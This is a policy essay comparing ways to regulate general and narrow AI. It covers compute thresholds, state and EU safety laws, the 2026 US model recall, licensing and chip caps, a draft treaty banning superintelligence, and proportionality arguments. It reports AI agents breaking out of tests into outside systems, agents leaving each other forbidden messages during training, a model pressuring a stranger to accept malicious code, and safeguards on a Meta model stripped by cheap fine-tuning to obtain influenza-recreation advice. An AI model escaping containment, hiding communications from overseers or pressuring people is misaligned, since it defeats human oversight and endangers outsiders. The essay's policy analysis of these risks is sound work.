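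The Hugging Face breach is good evidence for company-based rules, since better monitoring at OpenAI would probably have helped more than a different definition of the model. Such rules would also cover research that speeds up AI development. Developers would find them hard to avoid, because hiding a billion dollars of spending is much harder than making a model smaller.

Whether a rule is based on revenue or spending can determine which companies it covers. By April 2025 the start-up Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion and had nothing to sell. A rule based on revenue would have exempted the company, whose declared purpose was to build superintelligence, while a rule based on spending might have included it.

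Neither version does much about people outside the large companies. A small firm can distil a strong model from a larger one, and anyone can download published weights and train them further. A company-based rule can make the original developer consider this before publishing, but it does not apply to developers who are abroad or below the limit.

### Three hard cases

A precautionary rule is meant to prevent catastrophic harm, so its trigger should cover all the systems that could contribute to such harm and no others.

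*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an experiment that Urbina's employer, a small American drug company, ran for a conference on chemical and biological threats. The company's software normally looked for useful medicines and avoided toxic ones. When the company set it to look for toxicity instead, it took less than six hours to propose about 40,000 compounds that it rated as dangerous, including some known chemical weapons. Nobody made or tested any of them, and making a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules. Still, a narrow program had produced information that most people would want somebody to control.

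The European thresholds would not cover the chemistry software, because it was specialised and used little computation. A test of company size would not cover it either. The weapons trait in S. 5493 might, but it might then also cover a great deal of ordinary drug research, since a program that can recognise toxic compounds to avoid them can often find them as well. A judge might equally decide that chemistry software can't lead to superintelligence and is therefore outside the bill.

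**Large biological models.** Evo 2, which the nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, learned from DNA much as language models learn from text. It has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The formula for training computation gives 6 × 4 × 10¹⁰ × 9.3 × 10¹² ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is more than 20 times the European line for general-purpose models, but Evo 2 doesn't generate language or pictures, so it doesn't meet the test's other condition. The total is also below 10²⁵ FLOP, so S. 5493 wouldn't pause similar work on the basis of computation.

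Whether Evo 2 is narrow is debatable. It can predict the effects of mutations and help to design new sequences for many kinds of organism. These are distinct tasks, but they all belong to a single science. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI avoided the question by setting a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, against 10²⁶ for other models. Evo 2 would have been well above the lower threshold, but President Trump revoked the order a month before the model came out.

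A lower computation threshold for biology is a good way to find models worth examining, but it can't identify which ones are dangerous, because much of the danger depends on the training data. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants to make the model less useful for designing them. A smaller model trained on those viruses could be more dangerous with far less computation.

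A general model can direct narrow tools. In 2023 researchers in Switzerland and the United States connected GPT-4 to 18 chemistry tools in a system called ChemCrow, which planned the synthesis of an insect repellent and carried it out on an automated platform. The combined system could do this even though GPT-4 alone was not much use as a chemist and the tools couldn't plan.

The European rules and most company-based rules would cover a model like GPT-4. They would have less effect on someone who connects it to new tools, since this takes almost no computation and little money. A test of abilities works better if the law applies it to the complete system, but the system changes each time someone adds a tool. The same problem arises with Drexler's collection of services, in which perhaps no single part is general.

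The table adds two more ordinary systems, to show what each test might wrongly include.

| Case | Computation and breadth (EU) | Listed traits (S. 5493) | Size of developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-design software set to find toxic compounds | Misses | May catch, along with ordinary drug research | Misses |
| Evo 2 | Probably misses | Unclear | Probably misses |
| General model directing narrow tools | Catches the model, but often not the person who adds tools | Catches if the complete system has a listed trait | Catches a large developer, misses a small one |
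| Large model that only transcribes speech | Correctly leaves out | Correctly leaves out | Wrongly includes if the rule covers all of a large company's models |
| Small chatbot that can tell a convincing lie | Includes, usually without the systemic-risk duties | Wrongly includes if any deception counts | Leaves out unless the company is large |

### Generality or dangerous abilities?

Specific dangerous abilities are a better trigger for serious restrictions than generality. A model that helps people make a biological weapon is dangerous whatever else it can do, while a broad model without any such ability may need only rules on how it is used. The drug-design case would make a catastrophic-risk law based on generality especially hard to justify to the public, because the law would cover a harmless chatbot but exempt a program that proposes poisons.

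However, generality is still a good reason to require testing. A list of abilities includes only the dangers its writers thought of, and nobody had listed "pressures a stranger into accepting malicious code" before Mythos 5 tried it. Experts can work through most of the plausible misuses of a chemistry program but not of a general model, so someone has to keep looking for new ones.

Abilities are also expensive to measure well. Suppose a law restricts any model that doubles a novice's chance of completing a set of laboratory tasks from 6.5%, about the success rate in the trial with 153 people, to 13%. A trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. Few developers could run one for every new model, so regulators would usually have to rely on cheaper tests that are less informative about the real world.

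The most workable arrangement is probably to use computation, breadth or company spending to decide who has to test and report, and then use the test results to decide what to restrict. Narrow models in dangerous fields such as virology would need their own, lower thresholds for testing. The physicist Anthony Aguirre instead proposes stricter rules for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. These rules would cover the systems most likely to escape human control, but would do little to stop a terrorist from using a narrow tool.

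A regulator can't measure a model's abilities before the model exists. A rule that applies before training has to rely on the planned computation, the developer's spending and what earlier models could do, so it will sometimes delay models that would have been harmless.

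## What can be required before a general system is trained or released?

The table lists six requirements, from mildest to most severe, that a government can impose on a company planning to build a general model.

| Measure | What the developer must do | When | How others can check | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a training run | Tell an agency how large the run will be | Before or during training | Company records, chip purchases, electricity use | EU |
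| Safety plan | Write down how it handles severe risks, and follow the plan | Before release | Incident reports, whistleblowers | California, EU, and New York from January 2027 |
| Outside testing | Give testers access to the model | Before release | The testers' own results | Mostly voluntary, in the US and Britain |
| Licence | Persuade an agency that the model is safe enough | Before release, or before training | Audits, and loss of the licence | China, for public chatbots |
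| Cap on computation | Stay below a fixed limit | During training and use | Inspectors, or meters in the chips | Nowhere |
| Ban | Not build the system | Before training | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Nowhere |

### Notice of a training run

In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, the threshold for stricter duties. Companies plan and pay for training runs of that size months ahead, so a developer normally knows before training starts. In the United States, an executive order by President Biden required similar reports until President Trump revoked it.

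Requiring developers to notify a regulator delays nobody and costs very little. The regulator learns whom to question and when, which could have helped in May 2026, when OpenAI's agents began leaving each other forbidden messages during training. But a regulator that only receives notices has no power to stop a system from being trained or released.

Very large training runs are hard to hide. A cluster of 100,000 chips draws roughly 150 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes, so the electricity company, the landlord and the chip seller all know about it. But they don't know what the chips are computing, so a developer could report a run as smaller than it is. Someone would have to inspect the developer's records to check the reported size.

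### Safety plans in California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law covers a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations only if its makers designed it for general output and it can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The law therefore excludes narrow systems of any size.

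The law firm Mayer Brown lists three main duties for developers: publish a safety framework, post a report before offering a new model to others, and send catastrophic risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services. These assessments cover the developer's internal use of its models, which rules on release would miss. Earlier proposals would also have required a "kill switch" and outside audits, but Steptoe notes that lawmakers dropped both.

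Each company writes its own framework and then has to follow it, so a developer that promises more can break the law more easily. Without audits, the state has to rely mostly on what companies report and what their employees disclose, so the law also protects whistleblowers.

The rules on reporting incidents are narrow. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most qualifying incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The breach of Hugging Face injured nobody, so the only clause that might have required OpenAI to report it is one about models that deceive their developer to escape monitoring.

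The state attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, 2025). That is 0.002% of annual sales for a company that sells $50 billion a year, so such a company probably worries more about bad publicity.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law, partly because Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on it. When she signed the bill in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act closer to California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, the same as in California.

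New York's law differs from California's in two ways that could matter: developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules as well as enforce the law. If the department examines AI developers the way it already supervises banks and insurers, New York could end up with a much stricter regime than California without passing another law, but this won't be clear until the department has written its rules.

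### Europe's two tracks

The EU's AI Act regulates both narrow and general systems, and in one respect it is more precautionary about the narrow ones. Before selling a system for a "high-risk" use, such as credit scoring or hiring, its maker must manage the risks, check the quality of the data, keep technical records, design the system so that people can oversee it, and confirm that it meets the legal requirements. These duties apply before anyone has been harmed, although for most high-risk uses the maker confirms compliance itself.

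Developers of general-purpose models must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has systemic risk, they must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. They don't need permission to train or release it.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to send the European Commission a safety framework and a report on each model, and to use outside evaluators in many cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

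The EU changed the timetable with a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems, which are shown here beside the dates for general-purpose models.

| Date | High-risk uses | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | | Duties begin for new models |
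| 2 August 2026 | Original starting date, now postponed | European Commission can enforce the duties |
| 2 August 2027 | | Models sold before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring | |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in products that EU safety law already covers | |

The postponement happened mainly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance weren't ready. But according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, some new prohibitions still began on 2 December 2026, as did a duty to make existing systems comply with rules on synthetic images, sound and text.

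For at least 16 months, the EU can enforce its rules on general-purpose models while most of its special rules on high-risk systems aren't in force. This fits the argument that general models need earlier attention, but the gap resulted from late paperwork, not from a decision that narrow systems were safer. A language model that a bank uses to score borrowers will eventually be subject to both sets of rules. The model's developer will be responsible for the model, and the company that turns it into a credit scorer will have to show that it works for that purpose.

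### The first investigations

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the duties on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. The Digital Omnibus also gave the office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales. For a company that sells $50 billion a year, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

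OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first to face these powers, because their agents broke into other organisations' systems. The European Commission asked both companies for information in October, including whether the breaches affected anyone in the EU. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission may open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. Officially, it is still assessing the companies' replies.

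The companies have a plausible defence, because the AI Act exempts research and the breaches happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already disputing the law's reach in October. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research.

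The European Commission's guidelines support its case, since they treat a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run. If a company later sells the model, its duty to assess risks would cover most of the training and testing. This is harder to apply to OpenAI's research model, which the company never planned to sell. If the exemption covers such models, Europe's rules will not apply to the stage at which the most serious known incidents happened. A court may have to decide, which could take years.

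### Testing before release in the United States

In early June 2026, US President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" in which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated explicitly that it did not create a licensing requirement. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued that the framework provided the basic structure for workable oversight but should have been mandatory.

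A week or so later, the government showed that it could compel a company anyway. On 12 June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the directive concerned foreign use of Mythos and Fable. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

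*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. This seems fair, because a developer that has watched a rival lose its best products for 19 days is unlikely to treat the next request as optional. But licensing systems normally have published rules, and this framework was still secret in mid-October. Outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments, a restriction that could affect the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

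Even before the withdrawals, Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking and accountability in court. The Anthropic case supports his objection. Officials acted quickly, which is useful in an emergency, but outsiders can't check whether they would treat another company's equally capable model the same way. In its 2000 guidance on precaution, the European Commission asked for this consistency, along with an examination of costs and regular review.

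Thirty days is also a short time to test a general system. METR needed eleven weeks to assess the pace of research at one company. A month is probably enough to find out whether a model can do something specific and dangerous, such as attack a known type of network, but not to explore the open-ended range of things people might do with it.

The withdrawals worked only because Anthropic hadn't published the models' weights. A regulatory system that relies on recalls therefore needs a stricter rule for developers who plan to publish weights, and it isn't public whether the American framework has one.

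The order seems to leave narrow systems largely free of requirements, since it concerns top models. But without a published definition of those models, the maker of a powerful biology model can't be sure whether the order applies.

### Licences

A licence puts the burden of proof on the developer, as drug approval does. China has the closest equivalent for general-purpose AI. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, which in practice works much like a licence.

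China requires government approval before release and still has a large AI industry. Its system is weak evidence that licensing prevents catastrophes, because the assessments deal largely with political and other forbidden content. The system also exempts models that companies don't offer to the public, an exemption similar to Europe's for research.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a licensing scheme to guard against loss of control. He asks whether an AI system is strong in each of three properties. It is strong in autonomy if it can carry out long tasks without much supervision, in generality if it can do many things nobody specifically trained it to do, and in intelligence if it matches human experts at its best tasks.

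| Strong in | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One property | Nothing | Depends on the use; may need an approved safety case |
| Two properties | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Approved safety case with stronger guarantees, including an off switch that nobody can remove |

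A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the chance of serious harm is below a set level. The top row would cover most credit formulas. AlphaFold and self-driving cars have only one of the properties, so their makers could train them freely. Aguirre makes an exception for especially dangerous fields and would put an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it is narrow and can't act by itself. This exception addresses much of the problem of programs that propose poisons.

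When Aguirre published the essay in March 2025, he classed GPT-4 as strong only in generality. Many of today's leading agents work for hours without supervision, match experts in several fields and do a wide range of tasks, so they would probably need approval before training. Developers would have an incentive to argue otherwise, and parts of the definition are open to interpretation. For example, a company and a regulator could disagree about what "without significant human oversight" means.

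The plan also relies on liability, since agencies take years to set up. Anyone who builds or runs a system with all three properties would be liable for the harm it does, even if nobody was careless. Makers who can show that their system is weak, narrow or passive could instead face ordinary liability, under which victims normally have to prove fault. This would give companies a financial reason to build limited tools. But like any remedy after the event, liability deters people only if somebody survives to sue and the company can pay.

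### Caps that chips could enforce

Aguirre separates what governments must prohibit from what they must manage. The main prohibition is on a runaway to superintelligence, and he wants that rule to be as clear-cut as possible. Powerful general systems short of superintelligence have too many grey areas for a clear-cut rule, so agencies would manage them through the tiers.

For the prohibition he proposes two caps, which governments could adjust later:

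- 10²⁷ FLOP for all the computation behind a model's output, mostly training
- 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running it

Developers would have to report their computation well below the caps, starting at 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The caps were above anything in use when they were proposed. A cluster that delivers 10²⁰ useful operations a second would now reach the training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 116 days.

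The training computation counted for a distilled model includes the computation used to train its teacher, the model whose outputs it learns from. Rules that count only the distilled model's own training leave this out. However, a company that distills someone else's private model may not know how much computation to report.

Aguirre's cap on speed looks less effective against amplification. It might prevent one system from thinking extremely fast, but by the earlier calculation it would still allow five million copies of a large model, so a company could run a workforce the size of a small country's.

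To enforce the caps, he would use the chips themselves. Phones already contain hardware that refuses unapproved software and can lock a stolen device. Similar features in AI chips could do several things:

1. **Report location.** A trusted station sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres.
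2. **Limit connections.** The chip communicates only with other chips on an approved list, which limits the size of a cluster.
3. **Meter use.** The owner receives permission for a certain amount of computation and needs new permission when it runs out. Withholding permission switches the model off.

Clusters above 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which could be the chip's seller. The governor would see how much computation the cluster did but wouldn't need to see the data or the model.

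This is fairly easy to enforce on ordinary companies, because a handful of firms design and make nearly all the relevant chips. Aguirre thinks those chips already have the hardware for a first version. He acknowledges drawbacks, including privacy objections and the fact that better algorithms weaken any fixed threshold.

Narrow systems would almost never reach the training cap. The scheme might still affect their owners, because its controls are in the hardware and apply no matter what it runs. A drug company with 2,000 H100s would need permission to keep using them even if it trained only chemistry models.

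### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for a ban. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. The draft treaty is meant to last until scientists know how to build superintelligence safely, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead it, and each could veto decisions.

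The draft has three levels for new training runs:

- **Below 10²² FLOP:** no approval or monitoring.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP:** the developer gives inspectors access to its code and data and uses only methods on an approved list. Training can't start until an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, agree in writing.
- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** prohibited.

These limits are very low. At the chip price and speed used earlier to estimate fine-tuning costs, a run of 10²² FLOP costs about $14,000 and one of 10²⁴ about $1.4 million. DeepSeek-V3, whose weights anyone can download, used roughly three times the 10²⁴ limit. The next table shows how long a cluster performing 10²⁰ useful operations a second would take to reach each threshold in current laws and proposals.

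| FLOP | Time on the cluster | Rule that starts there |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 100 seconds | Approval under the MIRI draft |
| 10²³ | 17 minutes | EU's usual test for a general-purpose model |
| 10²⁴ | 2.8 hours | Ban under the MIRI draft |
| 10²⁵ | 28 hours | EU's heavier duties; Aguirre's reporting |
| 10²⁶ | 12 days | California's and New York's laws |
| 10²⁷ | 116 days | Aguirre's cap |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They chose a low number because they think setting the limit too high is far worse than setting it too low.

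To check compliance, governments would move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into declared facilities within 120 days. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would have continuing physical access, and owners would need approval to move chips. Someone secretly running 16 H100s at full speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so small hidden clusters wouldn't help cheaters much at first.

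Scher and colleagues disagree with Aguirre about the technology. They think remote checks on chips are at an early stage, and that people could probably get around them if inspectors didn't know where the chips were. Aguirre's plan seems good enough for companies that mostly intend to obey the law. But meters seem unlikely to work without inspectors against a government that wants to cheat and can take chips apart in its own laboratories.

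Better algorithms also threaten this plan. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then reach it without telling anyone. The draft would therefore restrict research into better AI methods. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, assuming that at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Compliance with research limits is much harder to verify than the location of a chip, since a researcher can test some ideas on a small computer or just think about them.

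A larger gap in the draft is that it limits training but not the use of existing models, so most other kinds of amplification could continue. The draft was written with this in mind and seeks a halt before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe or substantially automate AI research. It was published in November 2025, and a year later METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If METR is right, the draft may already need the more intrusive controls on use that it was designed to avoid.

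The treaty also restricts narrow systems more than it first appears to. A credit formula would be unaffected, and the treaty's technical body could exempt self-driving cars, medical technology and other activities it considers safe, but either the United States or China could veto an exemption. Evo 2, the DNA model that took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be illegal to train without an exemption. Many university laboratories also own more than 16 H100s and would have to move them into monitored buildings, whatever they study.

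### Agreements without numbers

A short public statement in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, including researchers and public figures.

This is the strong form of the precautionary principle, because developers would have to wait until others were convinced. Requiring public support as well is unusual, since it could block a system that scientists thought was safe. The statement doesn't restrict narrow systems or general ones that fall short of superintelligence, but it also doesn't explain how anyone would detect a violation. Nobody knows how much training produces superintelligence, so any enforceable version has to restrict weaker models too, as the MIRI draft does and as the American bill to ban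 superintelligence would.

Britain wants an agreement that more governments could accept soon. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in
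- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check that developers manage the risks
- the public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham warned about AI that builds better AI without human direction, but none of the four guardrails includes a limit on training, a licence or a penalty. The UK AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Those standards will largely determine whether the compact adds anything to what California and the EU already require.

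The independent checks are the most promising part of the compact, because California's law lacks them and Europe's code makes them partly optional. Experts who could examine models during training might catch the sort of behaviour that OpenAI's staff saw and misunderstood. The compact would add much less if experts could examine only finished models, or only when a company invited them. Checks on developers also wouldn't show whether a government was secretly building its own system.

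The guardrails don't define which systems they cover. Requiring that people be able to intervene makes good sense for a general agent but little for a spam filter, so the compact will need a definition if it is to exempt narrow systems. The G20 includes the United States and China, the two countries that the MIRI draft treats as indispensable. But its agreements aren't usually binding, and a text that both countries can sign is likely to contain few of the measures in the lower half of the first table.

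## Would such measures be out of proportion to the risk?

A rule that stops a company from training or selling a model is proportionate only if it covers the systems that matter, no milder measure would protect people about as well, and people don't lose more from it than they gain. Critics think most rules on general-purpose models fail at least one of these tests. The break-even calculation can estimate what a measure costs, but it can't show whether the measure covers the right systems or what else a government could have done.

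### Rules on models and rules on uses

Wang and colleagues think that legislators can put little of substance into a rule for a general model, because its harms differ from one use to the next. Narrow systems for hiring, lending and screening tenants all help someone make decisions about people, and they raise similar worries about fairness and explanation, so one law can cover them together. A general model may leak a client's secrets when it drafts legal documents, introduce security flaws when it writes code, or produce something unsuitable when it writes a children's story. A single rule for all these uses has to rely on features such as size and training computation, which are easy to measure but reveal little about any particular harm, so the resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

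Companies can also avoid a technical rule by changing their methods. Wang and colleagues give the example of the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which covers plants altered with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers therefore turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, and the resulting crops may be just as risky, or more so. An AI developer could similarly try to reach the same ability with less computation to stay under a computation threshold. Such a threshold might also cover harmless work such as climate modelling, though the current European and Californian thresholds apply only to general models.

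They make three recommendations:

1. Regulate what people use AI for and what happens as a result, whatever the technology.
2. Use technical triggers such as computation only if rules on use are demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.
3. Look at the whole "risk chain", meaning the steps that lead from a bad intention to actual harm, and strengthen the steps that are already difficult.

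To use a biological weapon, someone must turn an idea into a genome on a computer, turn that genome into a living pathogen, and then grow, test and release it. A government can screen orders for biological materials and license laboratories without knowing which software a terrorist used. But it needs to check whether AI is making any of the steps toward a weapon easier, for example by finding a recipe that uses unregulated ingredients. If AI mostly supplies knowledge, controls on materials should still work, but cutting sensitive details from published papers would be much less effective.

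*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), by Bronwyn Howell for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reaches a similar recommendation for different reasons. Howell argues that the usual precautionary methods, such as sorting products by risk and testing them before sale, were developed around older "big data" systems and don't suit large language models. She prefers case-based rules for specific applications. If she is right, approval before release makes more sense for a credit scorer than for ChatGPT, which is nearly the reverse of the usual argument for treating general systems more strictly.

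### Harm that no rule on uses would reach

Three American law professors, Arbel, Tokson and Lin, take the opposite view in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. They want governments to regulate AI as a technology, from design and training onwards, and to require approval before development as well as before deployment. They call it "myopic" to regulate only applications, as an IBM representative had urged Congress to do.

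One reason is that a developer can't guarantee how people will use a general model. Researchers at MIT asked a model from Meta how to acquire the live 1918 influenza virus in order to release it, and the model refused. They then removed its safeguards with about $200 of further training, and it gave them step-by-step advice on recreating the virus. Meta had spent an estimated $5 million training the original. Getting the instructions isn't the hardest part of making a biological weapon, as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge. But a terrorist won't obey a rule about how a model may be used, so such a rule gives little protection once the model is public.

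Another reason is that things can go wrong during training. In an early OpenAI experiment, a programming error flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured text that human raters disliked. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. Arbel and colleagues would treat this as a major accident. That seems too strong for an experiment that hurt nobody, but a rule on uses would not have applied to it, because nobody was using the model.

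The agents that broke out of tests in the summer of 2026 affected outsiders. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) warn that a sufficiently capable model might escape from the best test environment anyone can currently build. No company wants to slow down alone, because a rival might gain a permanent lead. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientific protocols for AI research, which would be a much lighter measure than licensing each training run.

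Rules on uses also depend on the system having a user. Leicht notes in *AI Is Not A Product* that liability normally falls on a user who misuses a tool or a developer whose tool fails in its advertised use. Responsibility is much harder to assign for an agent that has vague instructions, works for several people at once or has escaped from its owner.

Leicht adds that rules on uses can be the heavier burden. The knowledge and teaching ability that make a model a good tutor for children could also make it a good instructor for criminals. Anti-fraud campaigners, biosecurity experts and trade unions will each ask for limits on the harm they know about, but few people will lobby for the benefits lost across all these fields. He would rather regulate the inputs to AI, such as computing power and the companies that build models, even if that allows some scams and other harms that stricter rules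 could prevent.

The two camps are closer than they seem. Wang and colleagues list biological weapons and loss of control among the catastrophic harms that could justify technical rules in advance. They would mainly object to a government using the same rules against discrimination or copyright infringement, where laws on how AI is used work better. Arbel and colleagues want approval to cover discrimination as well as catastrophe. Wang and colleagues' objection is strong here, because a regulator can't tell whether a general model will discriminate in lending without knowing how a bank will prompt it. But when harm occurs during development, the model hasn't yet been put to a use that a law could regulate, so a rule has to apply to the developer or the model.

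### When is a measure extraordinary?

Even a well-aimed rule is disproportionate if a milder one would be enough. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expected AI to transform the economy over decades and thought people could keep control of it without drastic measures.

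In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) admires that essay and agrees that growth and unemployment have looked normal so far. But he asks what happens if AI begins to build better AI. He writes that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They understand Thompson to favour extraordinary restrictions on what companies can release, though he doesn't specify any. In their view, a measure is more extraordinary if it has more of these features:

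- It restricts people because of harm that someone anticipates, especially when a less restrictive alternative exists.
- It burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

Kapoor and Narayanan don't reject every measure with these features, but they want a stronger justification for each feature a measure has. The table applies their test to some measures that governments have taken or could take.

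| Measure | Based on anticipated harm? | Burdens people not directly responsible? | Bypasses normal lawmaking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced withdrawal of Anthropic's two top models in June 2026 | Yes | Yes, if the worry is misuse | Yes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Mostly | Yes for misuse, no for loss of control | No |
| California's required safety plans | Yes, but the restriction is light | Yes for misuse, no for loss of control | No |
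| A law requiring developers to isolate and monitor models during tests | Only partly, since agents have already broken out | No | No |

How much justification a restriction on the developer needs depends on the kind of danger. If a criminal uses a model to write malicious code, the criminal is responsible, so restricting the developer needs a special justification. If an agent escapes from a developer's own test, the developer is responsible. A containment rule is therefore a fairly ordinary restriction, similar to the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses.

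The 2025 essay adds a principle about legitimacy, that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The belief that AI may destroy humanity is controversial, but so is a company's belief that its precautions are good enough, and the company relies on that belief when it exposes strangers to danger by training a risky model. The principle therefore doesn't clearly favour either side.

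### Uranium and encryption

Nonproliferation is meant to prevent harm by limiting who can build or obtain a capability. For nuclear weapons, this has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Kapoor and Narayanan think nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a requirement that is very hard to avoid. The main techniques for building AI, however, are widely known, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect rivals to match the leading models within months.

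Critics of these measures worry that a government that starts to restrict AI will have to keep adding restrictions. If it requires a license to release new models, people can use models with published weights instead. If it bans those, researchers can take their knowledge abroad. Supporters of restrictions should therefore state where they would stop adding them.

Some supporters do state this, including Aguirre with his two caps and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with the training limits in its draft treaty. But the treaty would also restrict research into better methods, which is much like the escalation that Kapoor and Narayanan fear. Advanced chips are a physical bottleneck too, but a weaker one than uranium, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given ability. Kapoor and Narayanan accept export controls on chips as a modest measure, but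 don't expect the controls to keep dangerous abilities out of reach for long.

Their other comparison is with encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed requiring such software to give officials access, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive decisions later removed these restrictions. Encryption now protects online shopping and banking, so a successful crackdown would have done great harm.

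The encryption case is good evidence that officials can exaggerate a danger and overlook benefits that don't exist yet. It is weaker evidence about irreversible harm. If officials had been right about encryption, some criminals would have escaped detection, and the government could have tried something else. In a contrasting case that Kapoor and Narayanan also mention, the United States expanded federal surveillance after terrorists began to use dynamite, and people largely accepted the expansion.

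### Resilience as the milder option

Their alternative is resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. When worms spread through the early internet and caused billions of dollars in damage, companies improved browsers and operating systems, installed fixes faster and paid people who reported flaws, and governments didn't restrict access to computers.

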